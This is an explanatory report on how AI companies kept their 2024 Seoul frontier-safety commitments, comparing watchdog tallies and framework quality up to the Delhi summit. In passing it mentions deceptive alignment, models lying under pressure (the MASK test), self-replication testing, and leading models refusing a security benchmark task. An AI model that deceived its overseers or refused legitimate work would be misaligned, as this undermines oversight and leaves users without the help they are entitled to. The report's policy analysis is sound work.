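# Verdicts on whether AI companies kept their summit safety commitments, from Paris 2025 to Delhi 2026

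## What the companies promised in Seoul and what counts as keeping it

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and no law enforces them. Sixteen AI companies agreed to them in May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting that Britain and South Korea co-hosted. Four more companies had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to publish, by the next summit in Paris, a safety framework explaining how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its frontier models.

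Academic researchers and watchdogs (organisations outside companies and governments that track or grade what companies do) have since judged whether the signatories kept their word. Their verdicts sometimes differ, partly because "keeping" a promise like this one can mean several things.

### The summits and the signatories

The summit series began at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration on the opportunities and risks of frontier AI, according to the UK government (2023). The companies made their promises on the first day of the next summit, held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. By the end of that summit, 27 nations had also agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

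The companies' deadline was the Paris summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025. Krishnamurthy reported in *AI Action Summit* that the meeting sidelined discussion of AI risks and that the United States and Britain did not sign its closing statement. Delhi hosted the fourth summit, the first in the Global South, in February 2026 (Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives its dates as 16 to 21 February, while News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) puts the end on the 20th.

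The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the original sixteen signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The later four are Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. Their names appeared on 7 February 2025, the Friday before the Paris summit opened, when the British government updated its web page, as MLex (2025) reported that day. The change log on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) mentions only the added names, so the newcomers apparently took on the same deadline with a weekend to meet it. (Magic already had a framework.)

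The twenty companies that signed differ in what they do and where they are based. Nvidia mainly designs chips, and Magic works on automating research and code. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen, and MiniMax and 01.AI later brought the number to three. Two prominent Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had not signed when Stelling, Murray and colleagues surveyed the field in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Seventeen Chinese developers made a separate but similar set of promises, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) describes.

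### What a safety framework is

Safety frameworks are older than the Seoul summit. METR, a non-profit that researches the safety of frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. The Seoul text drew on all three, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. Three of the sixteen signatories had already published the kind of document they were promising, so for them publication alone is weak evidence that the summit changed anything.

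*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) divides a typical framework into four parts. In the first, the company identifies how its models could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. In the second, it says how it will test for the dangerous abilities involved. The third sets out safeguards to lower the risk, such as restricting who may use a model or protecting its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run). The fourth covers governance: who makes decisions, who checks that staff follow the document, and how the company keeps it up to date.

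The threshold links the parts. It is the level of capability or risk at which the company says it must add safeguards or stop. One example from Anthropic's policy, excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In December 2025, METR counted twelve of the twenty signatories as having published a framework.

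### The text of the commitments

The full text of the commitments consists of an opening statement, three "outcomes" and eight paragraphs numbered in Roman numerals (reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

In the opening statement, the signatories commit to developing and deploying their frontier models responsibly, and to demonstrating how they have done so by publishing a safety framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". They may change their approach if they publicly explain why. They also affirm eight general practices, including adversarial testing of models (red-teaming), protection of unreleased weights, labelling of AI-generated audio and images, and public reporting of what models can and cannot do. These eight practices have no deadline and match, item for item, the promises that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023.

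Outcome 1 covers risk management in paragraphs I to V. In paragraph I, companies promise to assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment. In paragraph II, they promise to set out thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate safeguards, would be "deemed intolerable", and to monitor how close a model is to crossing them. They should explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. In paragraph III, they promise to describe the safeguards that will keep risk within the thresholds.

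In Paragraph IV, the strongest of the commitments, companies promise to set out in advance what they will do if a model's risks reach a threshold. They will apply safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and continue to develop and deploy the model only if that risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard can reduce the risk enough, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Paragraph V also commits them to keep investing in these measures and to take account of emerging standards and science.

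Outcome 2 has one paragraph, VI, in which the companies promise to keep the commitments in the first five paragraphs and to assign the roles and resources needed to do so. Outcome 3 covers transparency. In paragraph VII, the companies promise to be open with the public about how they carry out the earlier commitments, and to share more detailed information with trusted parties such as their home governments. In paragraph VIII, they promise to explain what part outsiders play in assessing their models' risks, the adequacy of their frameworks and their adherence to those frameworks.

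### Where the wording leaves room

Several of these duties are loosely worded. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the eight paragraphs, qualifying the assessment of risk before and during training, the use of evaluation results, the role of home governments in setting thresholds, and the sharing of confidential information. Much of the detail an outsider would want, including the reasoning behind the thresholds, is covered by "should" rather than the "will" used for the main duties.

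The stopping rule in paragraph IV depends on the company's own estimate of the remaining risk. The company also chose the threshold, which the definitions allow it to base on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, deployment contexts or other factors, though it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed it. The definitions do not cover "severe". By contrast, Alaga and colleagues define "catastrophic" as at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage, though they call the line somewhat arbitrary.

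The transparency clauses are the easiest to satisfy while disclosing little. Paragraph VII excuses a company from publishing anything that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society, and it leaves that judgment to the company. Paragraph VIII requires companies to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", so a company can comply by reporting that none do.

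The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a signatory with weaker models could argue that it had few or no obligations.

*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the agreement close to the best one could hope for short of every company adopting a specific policy. But the post also pointed out that the agreement's paragraphs do not determine where the thresholds lie or whether the safeguards suffice, and predicted that a company could publish a basically meaningless framework without people noticing.

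The text provides for no monitor and no penalty, as is common in such agreements. Wang, Huang and colleagues studied the 2023 promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They list four things a company can do when nothing compels it: stay out, claim to take part while changing nothing, carry out some of the measures, or carry them out in ways nobody can verify.

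An earlier agreement also gave reason to worry. At Bletchley, four major developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, the ministry answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the government's own press release but added that regulation would obviously have to accompany them. In the meantime, it was mostly civil society groups and academics who tracked whether the companies kept their commitments.

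### Five questions

A scorekeeper has to decide what to score. The single word "compliance" covers at least five questions, and each calls for different evidence.

| Question | What a "yes" requires | Basis in the Seoul text |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The signatory released a safety framework for severe risks by the Paris summit | Opening statement, with a deadline |
| Completeness | The framework contains what the signatories promised, such as thresholds and a stopping rule | Paragraphs I to VIII |
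| Quality | The thresholds and safeguards would keep risk acceptably low if the company followed them | General wording only, such as "effectively" in Outcome 1 |
| Conduct | The company did what it said it would do | Paragraph VI |
| External verification | A party independent of the company checked, using evidence the company did not select | None beyond the explanation due under paragraph VIII |

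The last three resemble questions in the research literature. Alaga and colleagues ask whether a framework would work if the company followed it, whether the company will follow it, and whether third parties can provide assurance on both points. A verdict on conduct differs from their second question because it covers what a company has already done. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, likewise distinguish a compliance review, which examines whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough.

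The verdict on a company can depend on whether it is judged on publishing a safety framework or on the framework's completeness. Tarnbrook, an invented company, signs in May 2024 and posts a twelve-page framework two days before the Paris summit, so it passes on publication. The framework names thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks and describes safeguards for each, but it omits what happens if the safeguards fall short. Tarnbrook therefore fails on completeness, because Paragraph IV required that information.

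Suppose Tarnbrook adds the missing rule in a revision. Every element is now there, but the company has set the biological threshold at the point where a model can take a complete novice through every step to a working weapon. A model that gets a trained biologist most of the way falls below that threshold and needs no extra safeguards. Tarnbrook now passes on completeness but still fails on quality. Stelling and colleagues warn of this gap in their own scoring, which gives a company credit for having a threshold even if it is set too high.

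Suppose Tarnbrook now lowers the threshold to a sensible level and promises to run a full set of tests before each release. In October a competitor launches a new model, and Tarnbrook rushes out its own with the biology tests half finished. Tarnbrook has failed to follow its framework, which is still as good as it was in September.

Or suppose Tarnbrook finishes the tests and the model passes. In the model card, the document released with a model to report how it was built and tested, Tarnbrook writes that the model stayed below every threshold but gives no results. Tarnbrook has done nothing wrong, but nobody outside can tell it apart from a company that skipped the tests and wrote the same sentence. Homewood and colleagues note that the people who carry out a framework know far more about it than almost everyone else, including senior managers, the board and most other employees.

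A company can fail one of the five questions and still pass a later one. For example, a laboratory that never published a framework might test its models with great care. Missing public evidence is therefore hard to interpret. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House promises, a zero meant only that they had found no adequate public documentation. They acknowledge that a company might have kept its promise without publishing proof.

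Not every "no" means that a company broke a promise. A signatory that missed the Paris deadline or left out thresholds altogether broke its commitment. Whether a weak framework also breaks it is less clear, because the signatories never agreed how low a risk had to be. Going without an outside check does not in itself break the commitment, but a favourable verdict on an unchecked company rests largely on the company's own account.

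## Which companies published a safety framework

By March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework. In December 2025, two months before the Delhi summit, the number was still twelve. Both counts come from METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

The twelve are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google (through Google DeepMind), Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six signatories had no framework on either date: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had each published a document that METR mentions but does not count.

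No company joined the list in those nine months, including those that had missed the Paris deadline, but several already on it revised their documents. OpenAI replaced a text it had labelled "Beta", Google DeepMind moved from version 2.0 to version 3.0, and METR dropped the word "Draft" from xAI's entry.

METR warns that listing a document does not mean endorsing its contents. Its count therefore measures only publication, while the Seoul Commitment Tracker website grades the documents' contents.

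### The rate depends on who is counted

Twelve of the twenty signatories (60%) had published a safety framework. These were ten of the original sixteen (62.5%) and two of the four that joined later, Magic and Nvidia. The other two, MiniMax and 01.AI, had not. They had a fair excuse at the Paris summit because they had joined so recently, but by December 2025 they had had another ten months to publish one.

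These rates include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already had frameworks when they signed. Of the other thirteen original signatories, seven (54%) published one. Even that figure probably overstates the summit's effect, because some of the seven might have published anyway.

Other sources largely agree on the facts but give different figures. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, write that eight of the twenty signatories failed to honour their commitment, whereas METR names six companies without a framework. IBM and Samsung account for the difference. Subtracting METR's six from twenty gives a publication rate of 70%, ten percentage points above METR's own count.

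The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades only nine AI developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven of them signed in Seoul, and the index records a published framework for five of those seven, or 71%. Because the index covers leading companies, it leaves out most of the smaller signatories that never published a framework.

The table shows how far the March 2025 rate moves when the borderline documents, discussed below, go in or out.

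| What counts as published, March 2025 | All twenty signatories | Original sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| METR's count | 12 (60%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| METR's count plus IBM and Samsung | 14 (70%) | 12 (75%) |
| METR's count without xAI's draft | 11 (55%) | 9 (56%) |
| METR's count without xAI's draft or Cohere | 10 (50%) | 8 (50%) |

Between 50% and 70% of the signatories had published a safety framework for severe risks, depending on how strictly one reads the promise to do so. METR's 60% is a reasonable middle figure, but another reviewer could judge four of the companies differently.

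The companies promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit, but the list dates from March, so it cannot show which of the twelve met that deadline.

### IBM, Samsung and Cohere

IBM published a post on its newsroom blog with a title that calls it a safety and governance framework. According to METR's list, the post summarises the company's existing governance practices and is not a framework for managing severe risks. If that description is right, IBM did not keep its Seoul commitments, which included setting thresholds and planning what to do when a model reaches them.

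METR has not been entirely firm about this, though. In a footnote to its March 2025 report on the twelve frameworks, it wrote that other companies, "such as IBM and Samsung", had published similar documents in response to the Seoul commitments. Someone who read only the footnote would probably conclude that both companies had complied.

Samsung presents its document as an AI safety framework, but METR describes it as one for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or an appliance instead of in a data centre. A model small enough for a phone is unlikely to be among the world's most capable. Samsung could reply that the commitments therefore require little of it, but then it is unclear why it signed them.

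METR counts Cohere's framework, although its contents differ quite a bit from what the Seoul text describes. The risks it covers include malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code, and METR notes that it concentrates on risks to Cohere's business customers. In March 2025, METR found only three of the nine elements it looks for: security for the model's weights, some form of accountability, and a plan for updating the document. It found no capability thresholds or conditions for halting development or deployment.

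Based on METR's brief descriptions, it is hard to state a rule that includes Cohere but excludes Samsung. Both companies wrote about the safety of the products they sell, and neither description suggests much attention to catastrophic risks. Perhaps Cohere was included because the title of its document presents it as a framework for frontier models.

### xAI's draft

xAI is the most awkward case because it released an eight-page draft early, in February 2025, but finished it late. In *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, a TechCrunch article of 13 May, Wiggers (2025) placed the release at the February summit in Paris, which the article misidentified as the Seoul summit. The copy that METR linked to is dated 20 February, nine days after the summit closed, so it may be a later version.

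xAI's draft framework applied only to unspecified future models "not currently in development", Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The draft therefore placed no limits on any model that xAI was selling or building at the time. It also did not explain how the company would identify and apply safeguards. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the draft consisted largely of placeholders.

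xAI had set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version. The day passed without one, as a watchdog called the Midas Project noticed and Wiggers then reported. By mid-July the company had released a new model, Grok 4, without a model card, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI (2025) dated its finished Risk Management Framework 20 August, more than three months after its own deadline and more than six after the Paris summit.

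xAI removed the draft's tentative wording in some places but not everywhere. The draft outlined thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to manage safety, and the final August version still outlined ones that xAI "may utilize".

xAI's framework also contained two numerical limits, both quoted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. xAI would accept a model for deployment if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, and answered fewer than one in twenty restricted queries. The post calls these limits "near-meaningless" and says xAI did not state whether its model had met the second.

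Both of xAI's limits concern how a model behaves, whereas most other companies' thresholds concern what a model can do. A model able to explain how to make a nerve agent could pass xAI's test by refusing to do so in 19 cases out of 20, or slightly more. Under a capability threshold, that ability alone would trigger extra safeguards, on the assumption that someone will get around the refusals.

There is little evidence that xAI removed capability thresholds between February and August. METR credited xAI with them in March and again in December, when it was working from the finished text. The passage METR quoted from the draft was also tentative, mentioning benchmarks that might measure Grok's "dual-use capability" (its usefulness for both harmless and harmful ends). METR's tables also show that the finished version gained credit for conditions on halting deployment and for accountability,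 but lost the credit the draft had received for saying how often xAI would test its models.

xAI cannot fairly be said to have kept its promise to publish by the Paris deadline, because its draft covered no existing model and so did not tell the public how the company would manage the risks of its models. It had kept the promise by the Delhi summit, although by then it also had a legal motive. xAI (2025) issued a new Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework dated 30 December, which it said complied with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. That act, which Zhang and colleagues discuss under its bill number, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and took effect two days later. xAI (2026) has since published another version, effective from 30 June 2026.

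OpenAI's document was also labeled "Beta" in March 2025, but the label mattered much less in its case. METR's excerpts from it include a rule that OpenAI could deploy only models scoring "medium" or below after safeguards, with no indication that the rule would take effect only with a future model.

### The Chinese signatories

Zhang and colleagues report that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, compared with twelve of the other seventeen. This comparison is limited because three companies are a small sample and two of them had signed at the last moment. Companies elsewhere also failed to publish one, including Inflection AI in the United States, Mistral in France and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

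In December 2024, seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed their own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, organised by an industry alliance under the guidance of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) compared these with the Seoul commitments and found enough shared language to suggest that the Seoul text had directly inspired them. Both cover red-teaming, openness about what models can and cannot do, and internal structures for safety. The Chinese text covers data and infrastructure protection more fully and includes a line on open-source models.

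Singer describes the Seoul commitments as fundamentally about red lines, meaning the risks a company will not accept and the steps it will take if a model poses them. The main difference is that the Chinese commitments lack this focus. A company could honour them by testing every model before release without ever telling the public what result would make it stop. Signing the Chinese commitments is therefore no substitute for the framework that Zhipu, which signed both, had promised in Seoul.

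Two weeks before the Paris summit, Singer hoped more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments and publish frameworks there. MiniMax and 01.AI did sign.

Since August 2023, China has required providers of public-facing generative AI that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues note that these rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. Voluntary disclosure is also rare. They cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking but did not publish the results.

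In July 2025 Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a detailed framework for other developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The same month, the industry alliance updated its pledge to call for stronger assessment of misuse "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed it.

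### Whether the six have published since

Two of the six companies, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), had still not published a framework by June 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence for its index until 3 June, lists both companies' frameworks as "not published". Where the index compares frameworks clause by clause, it quotes the Seoul commitments in Mistral's column because Mistral has no framework of its own to quote.

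The index does not cover Inflection AI, MiniMax, 01.AI or the Technology Innovation Institute. Zhang and colleagues' paper, presented in June 2026, repeats that MiniMax and 01.AI had not published frameworks, but its count of twelve frameworks dates from December 2025. For Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute, METR's December list is the most recent source.

Mistral may have a framework that it has not published. It has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits developers of the most capable models to set up a safety and security framework before putting those models on the market. If Mistral has done so, European regulators may know how it plans to handle severe risks, but an unpublished framework would still fall short of its promise in Seoul to publish one.

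It has become harder to argue that Mistral's models are too weak for the promise to matter. In October 2026 Mistral launched a preview of Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, and said that it ranked among the top five in the world on an independent index of how well models find and fix security flaws. The model scored 82% on one of the index's tests, in which models must reproduce a real software vulnerability and then patch it. This was the highest score of any model, partly because several leading rivals refuse the task. Mistral said it was red-teaming the model with cybersecurity companies and state authorities, and would release the weights for anyone to download by the end of the month.

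## Whether the documents contained what was promised: the verdict at the Paris deadline

Publishing a framework by the deadline met only part of the commitment, because the Seoul text also specifies what a framework must contain. The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit watchdog, compared the companies' documents with the commitment in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, a website launched on 10 February 2025, as the Paris summit opened. The tracker covered the original sixteen signatories but not the four that had joined three days earlier.

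The Midas Project, the group behind the tracker, campaigns as well as monitors. When it started, it said it would use public advocacy to push AI companies towards stronger self-governance. Its first major campaign pressed Cognition, a startup that makes coding agents, to publish a safety policy based on evaluations, much like the documents the Seoul signatories had promised. The group accepts no direct corporate donations from the companies it monitors or from their leaders, so it had no financial reason to flatter the signatories. As a campaigner, though, it could be expected to read their documents more strictly than the signatories themselves would.

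### Two verdicts on each company

The tracker gave each company two verdicts. One was on whether the company had publicly fulfilled every component of its promise, which the Midas Project summed up as adopting "red line" policies for evaluating risk. The main components are the thresholds, safeguards and stopping rule in paragraphs II to IV. A company could be judged to have fulfilled the promise fully, partly or not at all.

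The other verdict was a letter grade for quality. It covered the commitments as written and, where there was any evidence, how the company had carried them out.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, the ITU, reports that six companies had fulfilled the whole promise, four had fulfilled part of it and six had fallen short. The Midas Project gave Anthropic a B-, and no company earned a higher grade. Six earned an F.

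The ITU describes the six successful companies as having "fully met the commitments". This is too generous because the tracker mainly judged documents, while the Seoul commitments also cover what companies do after publishing them.

The tracker's author asked readers not to take the grades too seriously and called them one opinionated take. This seems right, at least for the letter grades. Whether a document deserves a C or a B- depends on how much vagueness the reviewer tolerates and how much weight the reviewer gives a good section on biological weapons against a thin one on governance. The count of fulfilled promises also involved some judgement, but it is more reliable, because two reviewers who look for a stopping rule in the same document will usually agree on whether it is there.

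### Why ten companies published and ten companies failed

In accounts of the Paris deadline, METR counted ten of the original sixteen signatories that had published a safety framework, while the Midas Project counted ten of the same sixteen that had left at least one part of the promise unfulfilled. These counts are compatible because four companies probably published a framework with something missing and so belong to both groups.

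| Original signatories | Number | Share of sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled every component | 6 | 37.5% |
| Fulfilled the promise in part | 4 | 25% |
| Fell short | 6 | 37.5% |

On this reading, the companies that fell short are the six original signatories missing from METR's count: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The Midas Project presumably gave these same six an F. If so, it gave IBM and Samsung no credit for the documents that METR had also declined to count.

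Of the original signatories, 62.5% published a framework, and 37.5% published a complete one.

### A comparison with METR's checklist

METR's March 2025 report is a rough check on the tracker. METR looked for nine elements in each published framework, including the thresholds and stopping rules that the Seoul text requires. The table gives METR's findings for the ten original signatories with a framework.

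| Company | Capability thresholds | Would halt deployment | Would halt development | Elements found, of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 8 |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 5 |
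| xAI (draft) | Yes | No | No | 5 |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 3 |

The top scores are somewhat less impressive than they look. METR drew up its list of elements in 2024 from the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so those three were bound to do well. METR also made some elements easy to satisfy. For example, an intention to set up oversight was enough for "accountability".

METR found that six companies, including Meta, have thresholds and a rule for halting both development and deployment. Six companies also passed the Midas Project's test, but Meta failed it, so at least one company passed that test although METR found it had no thresholds or only part of a stopping rule.

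That company was probably Amazon, which came closest. METR quotes Amazon as saying that once a model crosses a critical threshold, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". METR also found a condition for halting deployment if the safeguards are not ready, but none for halting development. The Seoul text says "develop or deploy", so a condition on deployment alone is not enough. Even an unreleased model can do harm, because a thief can steal its weights and the company's own staff can misuse it.

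Meta's case is harder to explain. In its framework, Meta says that if a model reaches the critical threshold and it cannot mitigate the risk, "we will stop development", which is about as close to paragraph IV as any signatory came. The Midas Project's announcement did not specify which component Meta had missed. It may have been a timetable for evaluations, the only element METR could not find in Meta's framework, since the Seoul text requires companies to assess a model before they deploy it. Or it may have been the wording of Meta's safeguards, which the tracker's author criticised separately.

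Whatever the reason, two organisations that follow these documents closely reached different verdicts on Meta within a few weeks of each other. Judging whether a document is complete takes more than a checklist, because the reviewer has to decide how firm a sentence must be to count as a promise.

### How a complete framework earned a mediocre grade

The Midas Project found every company's thresholds vague and incomplete, citing OpenAI and Microsoft as examples. A comparison of two frameworks that METR credited with all nine elements shows that a company can formally satisfy the Seoul text with a threshold that determines very little.

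G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, sets its biological threshold at the point where a model's capabilities "could facilitate biological security threats". Read literally, this wording is so broad that it might cover a good search engine. G42's staff could use it to conclude either that their models crossed the threshold years ago or that none will cross it for years.

To judge whether a model meets its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic compares what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, according to the text that METR excerpts. It assumes that the attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. People could still argue over the result, because the threshold doesn't quantify "significantly assist". But a tester could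 at least design an experiment around this comparison, by giving one group of volunteers the model and another group only the older resources.

A checklist gives both companies the same tick, and only a grade for quality can separate them.

Microsoft defends its looser wording in its framework, arguing that qualitative thresholds "offer important flexibility" while the understanding of how to assess and manage frontier risks is still developing. The argument has some merit, since xAI later set precise numerical limits that were little help in judging whether a model was dangerous. But Microsoft interprets its threshold after it has built the model, when it has already spent the money and perhaps set a launch date, so it has a strong incentive to decide that the model falls just short.

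The documents disappointed the tracker's author in both completeness and quality. Supporters of safety frameworks had hoped for a race to the top, in which companies would compete on safety to win talent and public trust, but the author saw little urgency or rigour to suggest one. Others had hoped that companies would try different practices and that lawmakers would turn the best into regulation. To the author, the documents seemed to differ mostly in how vague they were while still claiming to manage risk.

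A single letter grade for a whole document gives a company little help in improving it. Stelling and colleagues later complained that existing assessments were too abstract and lacked detail on which practices companies should adopt.

### What the frameworks did well

The Midas Project also credited many companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing serious risks that safety experts had warned about. The risks it listed were misuse for biological weapons and cyberattacks, models that act autonomously, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under observation while secretly pursuing other goals.

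The praise is better supported for some of these risks than for others. According to METR's list of what each framework covers, nine of the ten original signatories with a framework addressed biological or biochemical weapons (all but Cohere). Five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon) covered the automation of AI research. Only Google DeepMind's entry mentions deceptive alignment by name, although Naver and xAI covered the broader risk of losing control of a model.

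By the Paris summit, most of the companies that had published agreed at least on what to worry about first. Tyler Johnston, the executive director of the Midas Project, called the Seoul commitments "an extraordinary step forward" in the same announcement that reported ten failures. The watchdog accepted the idea of the commitments but criticized the companies' follow-through.

### Promises with an escape clause

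Some frameworks contain the right elements but add a condition that could cancel them. The tracker highlights two examples, one from Meta and one from Google.

Meta says it will protect a dangerous model against hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". One critic objected that a company could promise anything on those terms, even a million dollars to anyone who asks, because it would have to keep the promise only when doing so suited it.

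Google's framework says that the company's adoption of its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It says that some safeguards do much less good unless they are widespread, and it recommends those safeguards to the whole industry.

A defender of the companies can argue that a promise with such a condition fulfils the Seoul commitment, because the text they signed lets them change their approach if they publicly explain why and expects them to keep up with emerging science. DailyAI's *Tech companies across the globe commit to fresh set of voluntary rules* (2024) quotes Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, praising the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science" at the signing. A company that states its conditions in the framework is also being candid, since anyone who reads Google's document can see that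 its promise is conditional.

Google's reasoning also has some merit. Suppose two companies each have a model that could help someone make a pathogen. If one restricts access and the other lets anyone download the weights, a would-be attacker will use the second model, so the first company loses customers without making the world much safer.

The case against also starts from the Seoul text, which requires that public explanation. An escape clause lets a company depart from its safeguards without changing its framework or explaining why. The stopping rule in paragraph IV also makes no exception for cost or for what competitors are doing. Zhang and colleagues read that rule as a strong commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure to deploy. Meta's use of the words "commercially practicable" allows that pressure to affect its decisions.

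Google's condition is also circular. If every signatory wrote it into its framework, each could wait for the others, and none would have broken its word if nobody acted. Sixteen companies signed together in Seoul, presumably in part to avoid this problem. Google could reply that some important developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed. That is a fair reason to want more signatories, but Google knew which companies were signing when it made the promise.

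It is also very hard for an outsider to tell when a company is relying on such a clause. Only Meta knows what level of security it can afford, and companies disclose little about how they secure their model weights. When Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on their 2023 promises to the White House, the average for weight security was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

On balance the objections are stronger, but they apply more strongly to Google than to Meta. Meta's clause qualifies its protection against theft but does not change its stopping rule. If adequate security were too expensive, Meta would by its own rules have a risk it could not mitigate, and would have to stop development. That would limit the damage, but the weights would still exist and somebody could still steal them. Google's clause makes the company's use of its protocols depend on the rest of the field. Read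 strictly, Google's framework describes what the company would do if others did the same, which is less than it promised in Seoul.

Meta's thresholds have a related weakness. According to METR's excerpt, Meta bases them on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor's model already offers the same help, Meta could argue that its own model stays below the threshold.

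The tracker's author would have accepted documents like these as statements of intent, had the companies labelled them that way.

Anthropic's later conduct offers some support to both sides. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had the tracker's highest grade, dropped its core promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. According to Model Republic, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". By July, an Axios headline, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), described a wider retreat. Google could say that it had merely admitted in advance what would happen to any such promise under competition. But Anthropic had to rewrite its policy in public, so critics could compare the old version with the new. A company with a clause like Google's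 could make the same decision without changing its policy, and the Midas Project's newer dashboard, Watchtower, which logs changes to these policies, would have nothing to record.

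## How good the frameworks were: the grades available by the Delhi summit

At the Paris deadline, the Midas Project gave each company a single letter grade for quality. By the Delhi summit a year later, SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit based in France, had marked all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. It released a first set of ratings in July 2025, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported, and its researchers, Stelling and colleagues, published the full study that December.

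The scores were low. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. These figures come from a revision that appeared after the summit. Anthropic had 35% in the December version, and no company's overall score differed by more than one percentage point between the two versions.

### How SaferAI scored the documents

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from the way aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries manage risk. They sorted them into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

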